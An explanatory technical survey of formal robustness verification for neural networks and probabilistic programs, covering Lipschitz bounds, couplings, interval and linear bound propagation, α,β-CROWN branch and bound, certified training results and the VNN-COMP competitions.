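# Verifying Robustness of Probabilistic Programs and of Deterministic Neural Networks

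## What does it mean to prove a program robust, and where can randomness enter?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. In robustness verification, the requirement is that small changes to the input have only small, or harmless, effects on the output. Interest in such proofs grew with neural networks. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Szegedy and co-workers noticed that even the most accurate image classifiers change their answer when someone alters pixels by amounts too small to see.

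A trained network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. But probabilistic programs draw random numbers as they run, and many also adjust their results to observed data, so two runs on the same input can give different outputs. The requirement that the output stay the same can therefore fail even when the input is unchanged, and must be reworded for these programs.

Robustness can be defined mathematically even when correctness can't. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short routine computes the factorial of its input. That proof was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition, which "contains a cat" does not. Robustness doesn't need such a definition, because it only requires that nearby images receive the same label, whatever the label is. But it is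 a weak property on its own, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

### A network is a short program with many branches

Albarghouthi's smallest example of a network has one number as input, and as a program it takes two lines:

```
v := 2*x + 1
if v >= 0 then y := v else y := 0
```

The first line is an affine map, which multiplies by constants and adds a constant. The second is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Real networks do the same with vectors. Layer $i$ computes $y^{(i)} = \max(0,\, W^{(i)} y^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)})$, where training has fixed the weights $W^{(i)}$ and the biases $b^{(i)}$. Writing such a network as a program requires no loops. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues define a toy language with little more than affine assignments,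 branches and a command for random draws, and show that it can express convolutions, max-pooling and the other usual building blocks.

These programs are hard to verify because they have so many branches. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of branch choices, too many to check one by one.

Branches are also where robustness usually fails. As Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman point out in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012), a tiny change to an input can send a program down the other branch. This is harmless only if both branches give the same result at the point where the program switches. The two branches of a ReLU both give 0 at $v = 0$, so the switch is harmless. A classifier's last step, picking the label with the highest score, is also a branch, but its two sides give different labels, so the answer jumps at the switch.

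### Local robustness and Lipschitz constants

Take one input $x_0$ and a perturbation set $B$ around it, the set of changed inputs that the claim is to cover. Usually $B$ is a box or a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall x' \in B:\quad \operatorname{label} f(x') = \operatorname{label} f(x_0).$$

Albarghouthi's example is an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, where every pixel may change by up to 0.1. These changes allow infinitely many images, so testing cannot check them all. The proof is easy for the two-line program. With $x_0 = 1$ and radius 0.1, the output lies between 2.8 and 3.2, so a requirement such as $y \ge 2$ holds for every allowed input.

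Local robustness is a yes-or-no property. The Lipschitz constant gives a number instead. Over a region $R$ it is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\| \quad\text{for all } x, x' \in R.$$

The constant is local if $R$ is a bounded part of the input space and global if $R$ is all of it. The two-line program has global constant 2, but its local constant is 0 on inputs below $-\tfrac12$, where its output is always 0. A global constant can therefore greatly overestimate how sensitive the program is in a particular neighbourhood.

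Ordinary software can have Lipschitz constants too. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that sorting is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if each item of a list changes by at most $\varepsilon$, each item of the sorted list also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The shortest-path distances in a graph with $N$ edges have constant $N$. The list of nodes on the shortest path has no Lipschitz constant, because a slight change to one edge can switch the whole route. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) extends the idea from the values a program handles to properties of those values.

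A Lipschitz bound also yields local robustness. If the winning label leads the runner-up by 3 points, and its lead over every other label changes by at most 10 points per unit of input change, then no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the label.

Local robustness is a claim about single runs, while a Lipschitz claim is about pairs of runs. In local robustness, $x_0$ and its label are known, so one run on a nearby $x'$ that gets a different label refutes the claim. Refuting a Lipschitz claim takes two runs. If the two-line program outputs 7 at $x = 3$, we have to compare that with its output at another input. Computer scientists call a claim about single runs a safety property, and a claim about pairs or larger groups of runs a relational property or hyperproperty.

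In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues verify relational properties by putting two copies of the network side by side, letting both inputs vary, and bounding the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification queries, cannot express such properties without special tooling. Mangal and colleagues give another reason why most research has stayed with local robustness. Most networks probably don't have a small global constant, because nothing in ordinary training enforces one.

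### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every instance in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answers "don't know" is sound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly lets a verifier answer "proved", "refuted" with a counterexample, or "inconclusive".

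Most fast verifiers are sound and incomplete. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every reachable output, for instance from a lower and an upper bound on each neuron, and check that the set contains no forbidden output. The set may also include outputs that the network never produces, and if one of these is forbidden, the verifier raises a false alarm. Running the network on the suspicious input exposes the false alarm but does not prove the property.

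For ReLU networks, branch and bound can close this gap. The verifier picks a ReLU and treats the cases $v \ge 0$ and $v < 0$ separately. In each case the ReLU is linear, so it no longer needs to be approximated. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the splitting must end, though possibly after exponentially many cases. Whether this closes the gap depends on what the verifier splits. Fukuda and colleagues split on the differences between twin neurons, which tightens the bounds but leaves single neurons approximate, so their method remains incomplete. Completeness is even harder to achieve for general programs with loops. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their analysis is sound but incomplete because their language can express any computation.

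Soundness is always relative to a mathematical model of the program. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that verifiers commonly reason about real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones, so a property correctly proved for the model can fail for the code.

### Programs that draw random numbers

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with a command that draws random values and, in many languages, a command that conditions on data. Here is one in five lines, where Bernoulli(p) stands for a coin that lands "true" with probability $p$:

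```
input p
c1 := sample(Bernoulli(p))
c2 := sample(Bernoulli(0.5))
observe(c1 or c2)
return (c1, c2)
```

Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues work through this program with two fair coins ($p = 0.5$) in *Probabilistic Programming* (2014). Before the observe command, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. The command blocks the run in which both coins are false, leaving three outcomes with a total probability of 3/4. Dividing by that total gives each of them probability 1/3.

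One can picture conditioning as rejection sampling, in which the computer throws away every run that violates the condition and starts again. This doesn't work for an observation such as a temperature of 21.3 degrees, because practically no run would match it exactly. *Symbolic Semantics for Probabilistic Programs* (2023) notes that in some languages observe asserts that a condition is true, while in others it records a value as a draw from a distribution. In the second case, each run is weighted by how well it fits the data. In both cases, conditioning reweights the runs and then divides by the total weight so that the probabilities sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

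With $p = 0.6$, the same program gives the three surviving outcomes probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The meaning of the program is the map from each input to its output distribution. In *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2020), Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues write this map as $\llbracket c \rrbracket : \text{State} \to \text{Dist}(\text{State})$, where a state lists the values of all variables. A fixed neural network is a special case in which each output distribution puts all its probability on one value.

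Proofs for randomised programs follow the same scheme but are harder. In a deterministic program each input follows one path, so a proof can treat the paths separately. Hsu observes in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) that a randomised program which branches on a coin flip in a sense takes both branches, so a proof has to track their probabilities until the paths meet again.

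Two widely used languages of this kind are Stan, which statisticians favour, and Pyro, which builds on the deep-learning library PyTorch. As Bernstein explains in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), the user's program defines an unnormalised distribution over unknown parameters and data, and a separate inference engine computes the posterior. Computing it exactly is intractable for most realistic models, so the engine approximates it, often by sampling. A proof about the posterior that a Stan program defines therefore doesn't automatically apply to the numbers Stan outputs.

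### How far apart are two distributions?

If outputs are distributions, "the output hardly changes" requires a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to any event. For discrete distributions,

$$TV(\mu,\nu) = \max_A |\mu(A)-\nu(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |\mu(x)-\nu(x)|.$$

For two coins that show heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$.

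We can also reach this number with a coupling, which is the method that carries over to programs. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs whose marginals are the two distributions, so each coin, looked at alone, behaves as before. Levin, in *Coupling* (2010), builds one from a shared source of randomness, a single number $U$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first coin shows heads if $U \le 0.5$, and the second if $U \le 0.6$. The coins disagree only when $U$ falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens with probability 0.1. Tossing the coins independently is also a coupling, but a poor one, because they then disagree half the time.

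The total variation distance between two output distributions is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two outputs differ. Any coupling therefore gives an upper bound, and a prover can choose a convenient one. Hsu stresses that this is legitimate because a claim comparing two output distributions holds or fails regardless of whether the two runs share their coin flips.

Total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A program that always returns 0 and one that always returns 0.001 are at total variation distance 1, the maximum. The Kantorovich distance repairs this by taking the smallest average distance between paired outputs:

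$$d^{\#}(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\text{couplings } (X,Y)} \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(X,Y)\,].$$

The Kantorovich distance between two deterministic outputs is the distance between the outputs themselves, so it is 0.001 for the two constant programs. A Lipschitz bound stated with the Kantorovich distance therefore includes the ordinary bound for networks as a special case. If $d$ assigns distance 1 to every pair of different outputs, the Kantorovich distance equals the total variation distance, as Aguirre and colleagues note.

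### Four places for randomness

Local robustness requires every input $x'$ in $B$ to produce an output in $S$, the set of acceptable outputs. How this "for all" requirement changes depends on where randomness enters.

**The input.** The network is fixed, and its input comes from a distribution $D$, such as an image plus sensor noise. The claim is now

$$\Pr_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x') \in S\big] \ge \eta.$$

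Probabilistic robustness replaces the "for all" over inputs with a probability. *BaB-prob* (2025) tests it with Gaussian noise around correctly classified inputs and a required probability of $\eta = 0.95$. This guarantee is better suited to noise than to attackers, because the remaining 5% may be exactly the inputs an attacker would look for. Mangal and colleagues weaken the Lipschitz condition in the same way, requiring two inputs drawn from $D$ to satisfy it with high probability, given that they lie close together.

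**The weights, or noise inside the network.** A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights $w$ where an ordinary one has fixed numbers. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) studies

$$\Pr_{w}\big[\forall x' \in B:\ f_w(x') \in S\big] \ge p.$$

Here the "for all" over inputs remains, but inside a probability over weights. If a designer injects noise into the computation, the noise replaces $w$ in the same formula. The order of the probability and the "for all" matters. Suppose there are ten equally likely settings of the weights and ten possible inputs, and each setting fails on exactly one input, a different one each time. Then each input is safe with probability 0.9, but the probability that a random setting is safe on all inputs is 0. The same work also defines decision robustness, which takes the single best decision given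 the whole distribution over weights and requires it to be acceptable for every $x'$ in $B$, so the claim no longer contains a probability.

**The program's own sampling.** A probabilistic program $c$ takes an ordinary input and draws random numbers on the way. Its counterpart of the Lipschitz condition is

$$\forall x, x':\quad d^{\#}\big(\llbracket c \rrbracket(x),\, \llbracket c \rrbracket(x')\big) \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

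The bound must still hold for every choice of both inputs, and randomness enters through the distance between outputs. Such a bound is called expected sensitivity. Another option is to constrain the probability of an event, for example by requiring that for every $x'$ in $B$ the output is acceptable with probability at least $p$.

**Conditioning on data.** Now the thing that changes may be the observed data $y$, and the claim concerns the posterior:

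$$\forall y' \text{ near } y:\quad TV\big(\text{post}(\cdot \mid y),\, \text{post}(\cdot \mid y')\big) \le \delta.$$

Here the "for all" ranges over data sets, and the property must again hold for every one of them, not just with some probability. Dividing by the total weight adds a new difficulty, because that weight also depends on the data. A small program from Katoen's lecture *Probabilistic Programs. Verified. Push Button* shows the effect. It sets $w$ to 0 with probability 5/7 and to 1 otherwise, then draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean 6 if $w = 0$ and mean 2 if $w = 1$. Observing a count of 5 raises the probability of $w = 0$ from 0.71 to 0.92, while observing 4 would raise it only to 0.79. Changing one data point by one therefore moves the posterior by 0.13 in total variation.

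### Sound bounds and statistical guarantees

Once a claim contains a probability, a verifier can establish it in two quite different ways.

A sound bound on a probability holds with certainty. Li, Chen and colleagues compute such bounds in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) by searching for regions of the input space that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe regions have a total probability of 0.93 and the unsafe ones 0.02, the true probability of a safe output lies between 0.93 and 0.98, however the network behaves on the remaining inputs.

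A statistical guarantee comes from samples and holds with a stated confidence. If a verifier draws 1,000 inputs at random and finds no failure, it can conclude with 99% confidence that the network's failure probability on random inputs is below about 0.46%. The confidence is less than 100% because an unlucky sample could contain no failures even if the true failure probability is higher.

The labels in the literature do not always distinguish them. *BaB-prob* classes its method as sound and complete, yet its implementation estimates the probabilities by sampling, so its certificates are statistical, though very strong, with confidence above $1 - 10^{-4}$ on nearly all problems. Sampling can also enter when the claim itself involves no randomness. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of a fixed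 network's neurons from samples and uses the estimates to tighten its bounds. The conclusion covers the whole perturbation set, but holds only at the chosen confidence level.

Both approaches exist for Bayesian neural networks. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws weights from the posterior and checks each resulting network with methods for fixed ones, while *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) computes certified lower bounds that need no confidence level. Sampling is usually easier, since it only requires running the program or checking one fixed network at a time, but it takes many samples to show that failures are very rare. To conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than one input in a million fails, a verifier needs about 4.6 million samples without a failure.

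## How do propagated bounds prove that a fixed network is robust?

The simplest way to bound a fixed network's outputs over a whole perturbation set is to compute one interval per neuron, layer by layer. More precise methods also record how neurons depend on one another, which takes more time and memory.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, describes a box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, with one entry of each per neuron. An affine layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ maps them to

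$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. The centre changes like any ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in the direction that pushes the neuron furthest. The neuron's value then lies between $l = \mu' - r'$ and $u = \mu' + r'$. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier applies it to both ends and gets the interval from $\max(0,l)$ to $\max(0,u)$.

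To verify a classifier, the verifier adds a final affine layer that subtracts each other label's score from the correct label's score. If the lower bound on every difference is positive, the network gives the correct label to every input in the box. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

IBP is sound, but its bounds can be loose. Take a network with two ReLUs,

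$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2),$$

on the box with centre $(1, 0)$ and radius 0.5, and suppose that the requirement is $y > 0.5$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ both have centre 1 and radius $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so both lie between 0 and 2. The ReLUs leave these intervals unchanged, and adding them gives $[0, 4]$. That does not prove $y > 0.5$.

Yet the requirement holds, because neither ReLU receives a negative number on this box. Both simply pass their input on, so $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which lies between 1 and 3. IBP fails to prove this because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. An output of 0 would require both to be 0 at once, which is impossible because the first is 0 only at $x_2 = -0.5$ and the second only at $x_2 = 0.5$.

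### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Linear bound propagation bounds neurons with linear formulas instead of the numeric intervals used in IBP. Its best-known versions are the closely related methods CROWN and DeepPoly. They bound each neuron from below and above by linear functions of the previous layer, then substitute these functions backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. They insert the input box only after this substitution. In the example, $x_2$ cancels during substitution, which leaves $y = 2x_1$. The resulting interval is $[1, 3]$, which proves $y > 0.5$.

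The methods differ in when they take absolute values. Let $A = (1, 1)$ be the weights that sum the two ReLUs. IBP takes the absolute values of each matrix before multiplying, which gives an output radius of $|A|\,|W|\,r = 2$, while back-substitution multiplies the matrices first and gets $|AW|\,r = 1$. IBP can lose precision at every layer because taking absolute values first removes the minus signs that let terms cancel.

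When a coefficient is negative, the substitution has to swap the bounds, so a lower bound on $-3v$ requires an upper bound on $v$. Otherwise, the substitution is a chain of matrix products. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small convolutional network. But the matrices get large, because the verifier needs bounds for every ReLU before it can go on to the next layer, and it has to substitute back to the input again for each of these bounds.

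Singh and colleagues noticed that much of this work depends only on the network's architecture, such as which neurons feed into which. Their system Scepter does that part once per architecture and reuses the result for other weights and perturbation sets. It ran DeepPoly on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation finished analyzing in their tests had about 968,000 neurons. A completed analysis provides bounds, but on networks this deep they may be too loose to prove anything useful.

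### ReLUs whose sign is undecided

The example was easy because both ReLUs were linear on the whole box. With a larger radius of 1, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1. The input of each ReLU then ranges from $-1$ to 3, which includes the kink at 0.

CROWN and DeepPoly enclose the kinked graph between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

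$$\alpha v \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope $\alpha$ is free. A common rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u > -l$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, to keep the area between the lines small.

Here the upper line is $\tfrac34(v + 1)$. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives $y \le \tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac32 \le 4.5$. The true maximum is 4, and IBP gives 6. The lower bound depends on the slopes. Setting $\alpha = 1$ for both ReLUs gives $y \ge 2x_1 \ge 0$, which is exact, but setting $\alpha = 1$ for one and $\alpha = 0$ for the other gives only $y \ge -1$. All these bounds are sound, so a program can try many slopes and keep the best result.

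### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

Suppose the requirement on the wider box is $y < 4.25$. It is true, but the linear bound of 4.5 does not prove it. Branch and bound now splits the problem at an undecided ReLU:

1. If $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, the first ReLU outputs 0. Only the second needs a relaxation, and $y \le \tfrac34(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \le 3$. This case is done.
2. If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $x_1 + x_2$. With the relaxation of the second, the bound is still 4.5, so the verifier splits this case again.
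3. If also $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, both ReLUs are linear and $y = 2x_1 \le 4$.
4. If instead $x_1 - x_2 < 0$, the second ReLU outputs 0 and $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 3$.

Every remaining case stays below 4.25, which completes the proof. If a case had violated the requirement, the verifier would have found a counterexample.

The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way on networks with millions of parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes its developers' description. The program first computes CROWN bounds and improves the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, the kind of optimisation used to train networks. If this doesn't settle the property, it splits on an undecided ReLU and bounds the new cases, many of them in parallel on a graphics processor. It drops the cases it has settled and splits the others until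 none are left or time runs out.

The $\beta$ in the name concerns the split conditions. Case 4 above gave the bound 3, which $x_1 + x_2$ reaches at the corner $(2, 1)$. But this corner violates the condition $x_1 - x_2 < 0$ and doesn't belong to the case at all. To use the condition, α,β-CROWN adds a multiple of it to the bound. Since $-\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ is never negative in this case for $\beta \ge 0$, we have

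$$y \le x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $2x_2$, so $y \le 2$, the best possible bound. Any $\beta \ge 0$ gives a sound bound, so the program can also tune these multipliers by gradient steps. A poor choice only makes the bound looser.

The condition can also be used to shrink the box. In case 4, $x_1 < x_2 \le 1$, so the upper bound on $x_1$ drops from 2 to 1. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, added this kind of shrinking, called clipping, to α,β-CROWN. The program also uses cutting planes, extra linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and for small networks it can use a general-purpose integer-programming solver.

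Many verifiers split the input box when the network has few inputs, and split ReLUs otherwise. In either case the number of pieces can grow exponentially, since the problem is NP-complete. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

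### Training networks that bounds can verify

Even α,β-CROWN usually fails on networks trained without regard to verification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give an example in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image before the network learns from it. The network withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.41% of the test images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, or two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. But they could not verify any of the first ten images they tried within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are a small sample, but the outcome was the same for every dataset and radius they tested.

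Certified training therefore computes the loss from the bounds. For each training image, it computes IBP lower bounds on the differences between the correct label's score and the others, then applies the usual loss function to these worst-case differences. This gives an upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause. Lowering this upper bound moves the network towards weights for which the proof succeeds. Training normally starts with a tiny perturbation radius and increases it slowly, because with a large radius the bounds of an untrained network are too wide to learn from.

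Surprisingly, tighter bounds work worse for training. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the loosest relaxations give the best networks because they change more smoothly as the weights change. With a linear relaxation, for instance, a small change in the weights can switch the slopes it uses. Melis and colleagues point to a second reason, that training with IBP makes IBP itself tighter on the trained network.

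The two-ReLU network shows how this can happen. Give $x_2$ an adjustable weight $c$:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + c\,x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - c\,x_2).$$

On the original box of radius 0.5, and for $c$ between 0 and 1, IBP gives the interval $[1 - c, 3 + c]$, while the true range is always $[1, 3]$. Training to raise the lower bound therefore steadily pushes $c$ down. Once $c$ falls below 0.5, IBP can prove $y > 0.5$. The interval tightens because training shrinks the cancelling contributions of $x_2$ that caused the looseness.

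But this changes what the network computes elsewhere. At the input $(0, 1)$, the original network outputs 1, while the network with $c = 0.25$ outputs 0.25. If $x_2$ carried useful information there, the network has lost most of it. Real classifiers lose substantial accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues correctly classifies 88.67% of unaltered images, compared with 67.49% for a network trained with IBP alone.

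### The newest certified accuracies

Recent methods recover part of this loss by giving up soundness during training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on images altered by an attack. SABR propagates only a small box around the attacked image. Neither training loss is a true upper bound, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

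Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network that a new network, the student, learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the activations just before the teacher's last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's label probabilities even when an attack has altered the student's input. Both methods add an IBP loss. The table compares them with plain IBP and with new MTL-IBP networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP 2026. TinyImageNet is a harder image collection with 200 classes.

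| Dataset and radius | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | Melis and colleagues |
| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | Melis and colleagues |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP alone | 48.51% | 35.28% | Melis and colleagues |
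| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | Melis and colleagues |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP alone | 26.77% | 19.82% | Melis and colleagues |
| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% | Melis and colleagues |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| | MTL-IBP, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |

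The problem is nearly solved on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. AD-CERT reaches a certified accuracy of 98.53% at radius 0.1 and 93.98% at radius 0.3, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, however, years of work have raised certified accuracy about half a percentage point above plain IBP's, though ordinary accuracy has risen by almost nine points. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant does better here, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%.

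Some of these figures understate how robust the networks are, since an image counts as robust only if the verifier finishes its proof. For a wider MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of the test images robust and ran out of time on another 14.33%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true share is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers usually publish one combination that compares well with earlier work. Such a comparison depends on which trade-off they chose and how carefully they tuned the older methods. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method automatically for both accuracies and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the curves of best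 available trade-offs. Most older methods did better than their published results, so the progress of recent years was smaller than it had appeared, especially at larger radii. No method was best in every setting, but SABR tended to be best for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

The other 2026 results support this criticism. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. But when they retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.80%, not the published 64.60%. A 4.8-point gap between two runs of the same method makes a 0.37-point lead hard to interpret. The MTL-IBP networks in the table, which use a 2024 method, also beat AD-CERT on both measures in two of the three settings.

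### Inputs of any length

Texts can have any length, unlike images with a fixed number of pixels. Verifiers for models that read text usually treat each position as a further layer, so longer texts require more computation. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked when IBP can cover contexts of every length with a fixed amount of computation. They studied models such as Mamba, which read one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and summarise everything so far in a state of fixed size.

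In the simplest case, each number $h$ in the state follows the rule $h \leftarrow a\,h + u$, where $a$ sets how much of the old state is kept and $u$ is what the new token adds. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $u$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. As the text gets longer, the IBP centre moves towards 2 and the radius towards 0.2. Once the state is between 1.8 and 2.2, no allowed token can push it out. One calculation therefore covers the limit of infinitely many tokens. The box must be somewhat larger to cover finite texts, because the state starts at 0 and takes time to reach this range.

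This works for Mamba and similar models because their factors $a$ are never negative and each acts on its own entry of the state. Given the intervals for $a$ and $u$, repeating the step loses no further precision. It fails if the step rotates the state. Xie and Alanwar give a two-dimensional example with the matrix

$$U = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each step shrinks the state to about 85% of its length, and perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ never move it by more than about $4.7\,\varepsilon$. But IBP uses $|U|$, which drops the minus sign, so the box grows by a factor approaching 1.2 per step. After 50 steps its radius exceeds $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$. The cause is the same as in the two-ReLU network, but here the error keeps compounding. Discs avoid the problem in this example because a rotated disc is still a disc. IBP boxes can also grow in LSTMs and GRUs, two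 older types of recurrent network, even though the true states contract.

The certificates cover any number of repetitions of a passage, even if each copy is perturbed differently. They can also cover every text over a chosen set of tokens, but in tests the bounds were useful mainly when the set contained a single token. The trained models were small. On one task, minGRU models kept certificates for every number of repetitions with over 80% ordinary accuracy, while two of three Mamba models trained the same way fell below 78%.

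### The verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP, founded in 2020, tests verifiers on problems set by others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the rules. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. The tools run on rented computers of equal cost, and their developers must fix all parameters before seeing the final test sets. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns none. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so a tool that guesses needs more than 15 correct guesses for every wrong one to gain points. In each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others receive proportionate scores.

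If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They can therefore detect a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Two benchmarks test directly for false proofs. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as ReLU networks, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss.

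In 2025 the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. They included 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, networks that predict solutions to an optimisation problem in power grids, sentence filters for medical chatbots, and the image classifier VGG-16 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1566.9 of 1600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1430.2), PyRAT (1228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances and NeuralSAT solved 2,437. SobolBox searches by sampling and reports a property as proved if the sampled outputs look safe. It gave 55 wrong answers, compared with 7 from all the other tools combined.

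The 2026 competition took place in July in Lisbon, with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The winner's share of solved instances was 94%:

| Tool | Score (of 2400) | Solved, of 3,373 instances | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
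| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |

The runner-up, vibecheck, is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's AI programming tool, Claude Code, write it within two months. It combines known techniques, including linear bounds with tuned slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor, and may include a new variant of branch and bound.

Ladner and colleagues also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, it suggests that simple attacks find most violations, while most proofs need more than one round of bounds.

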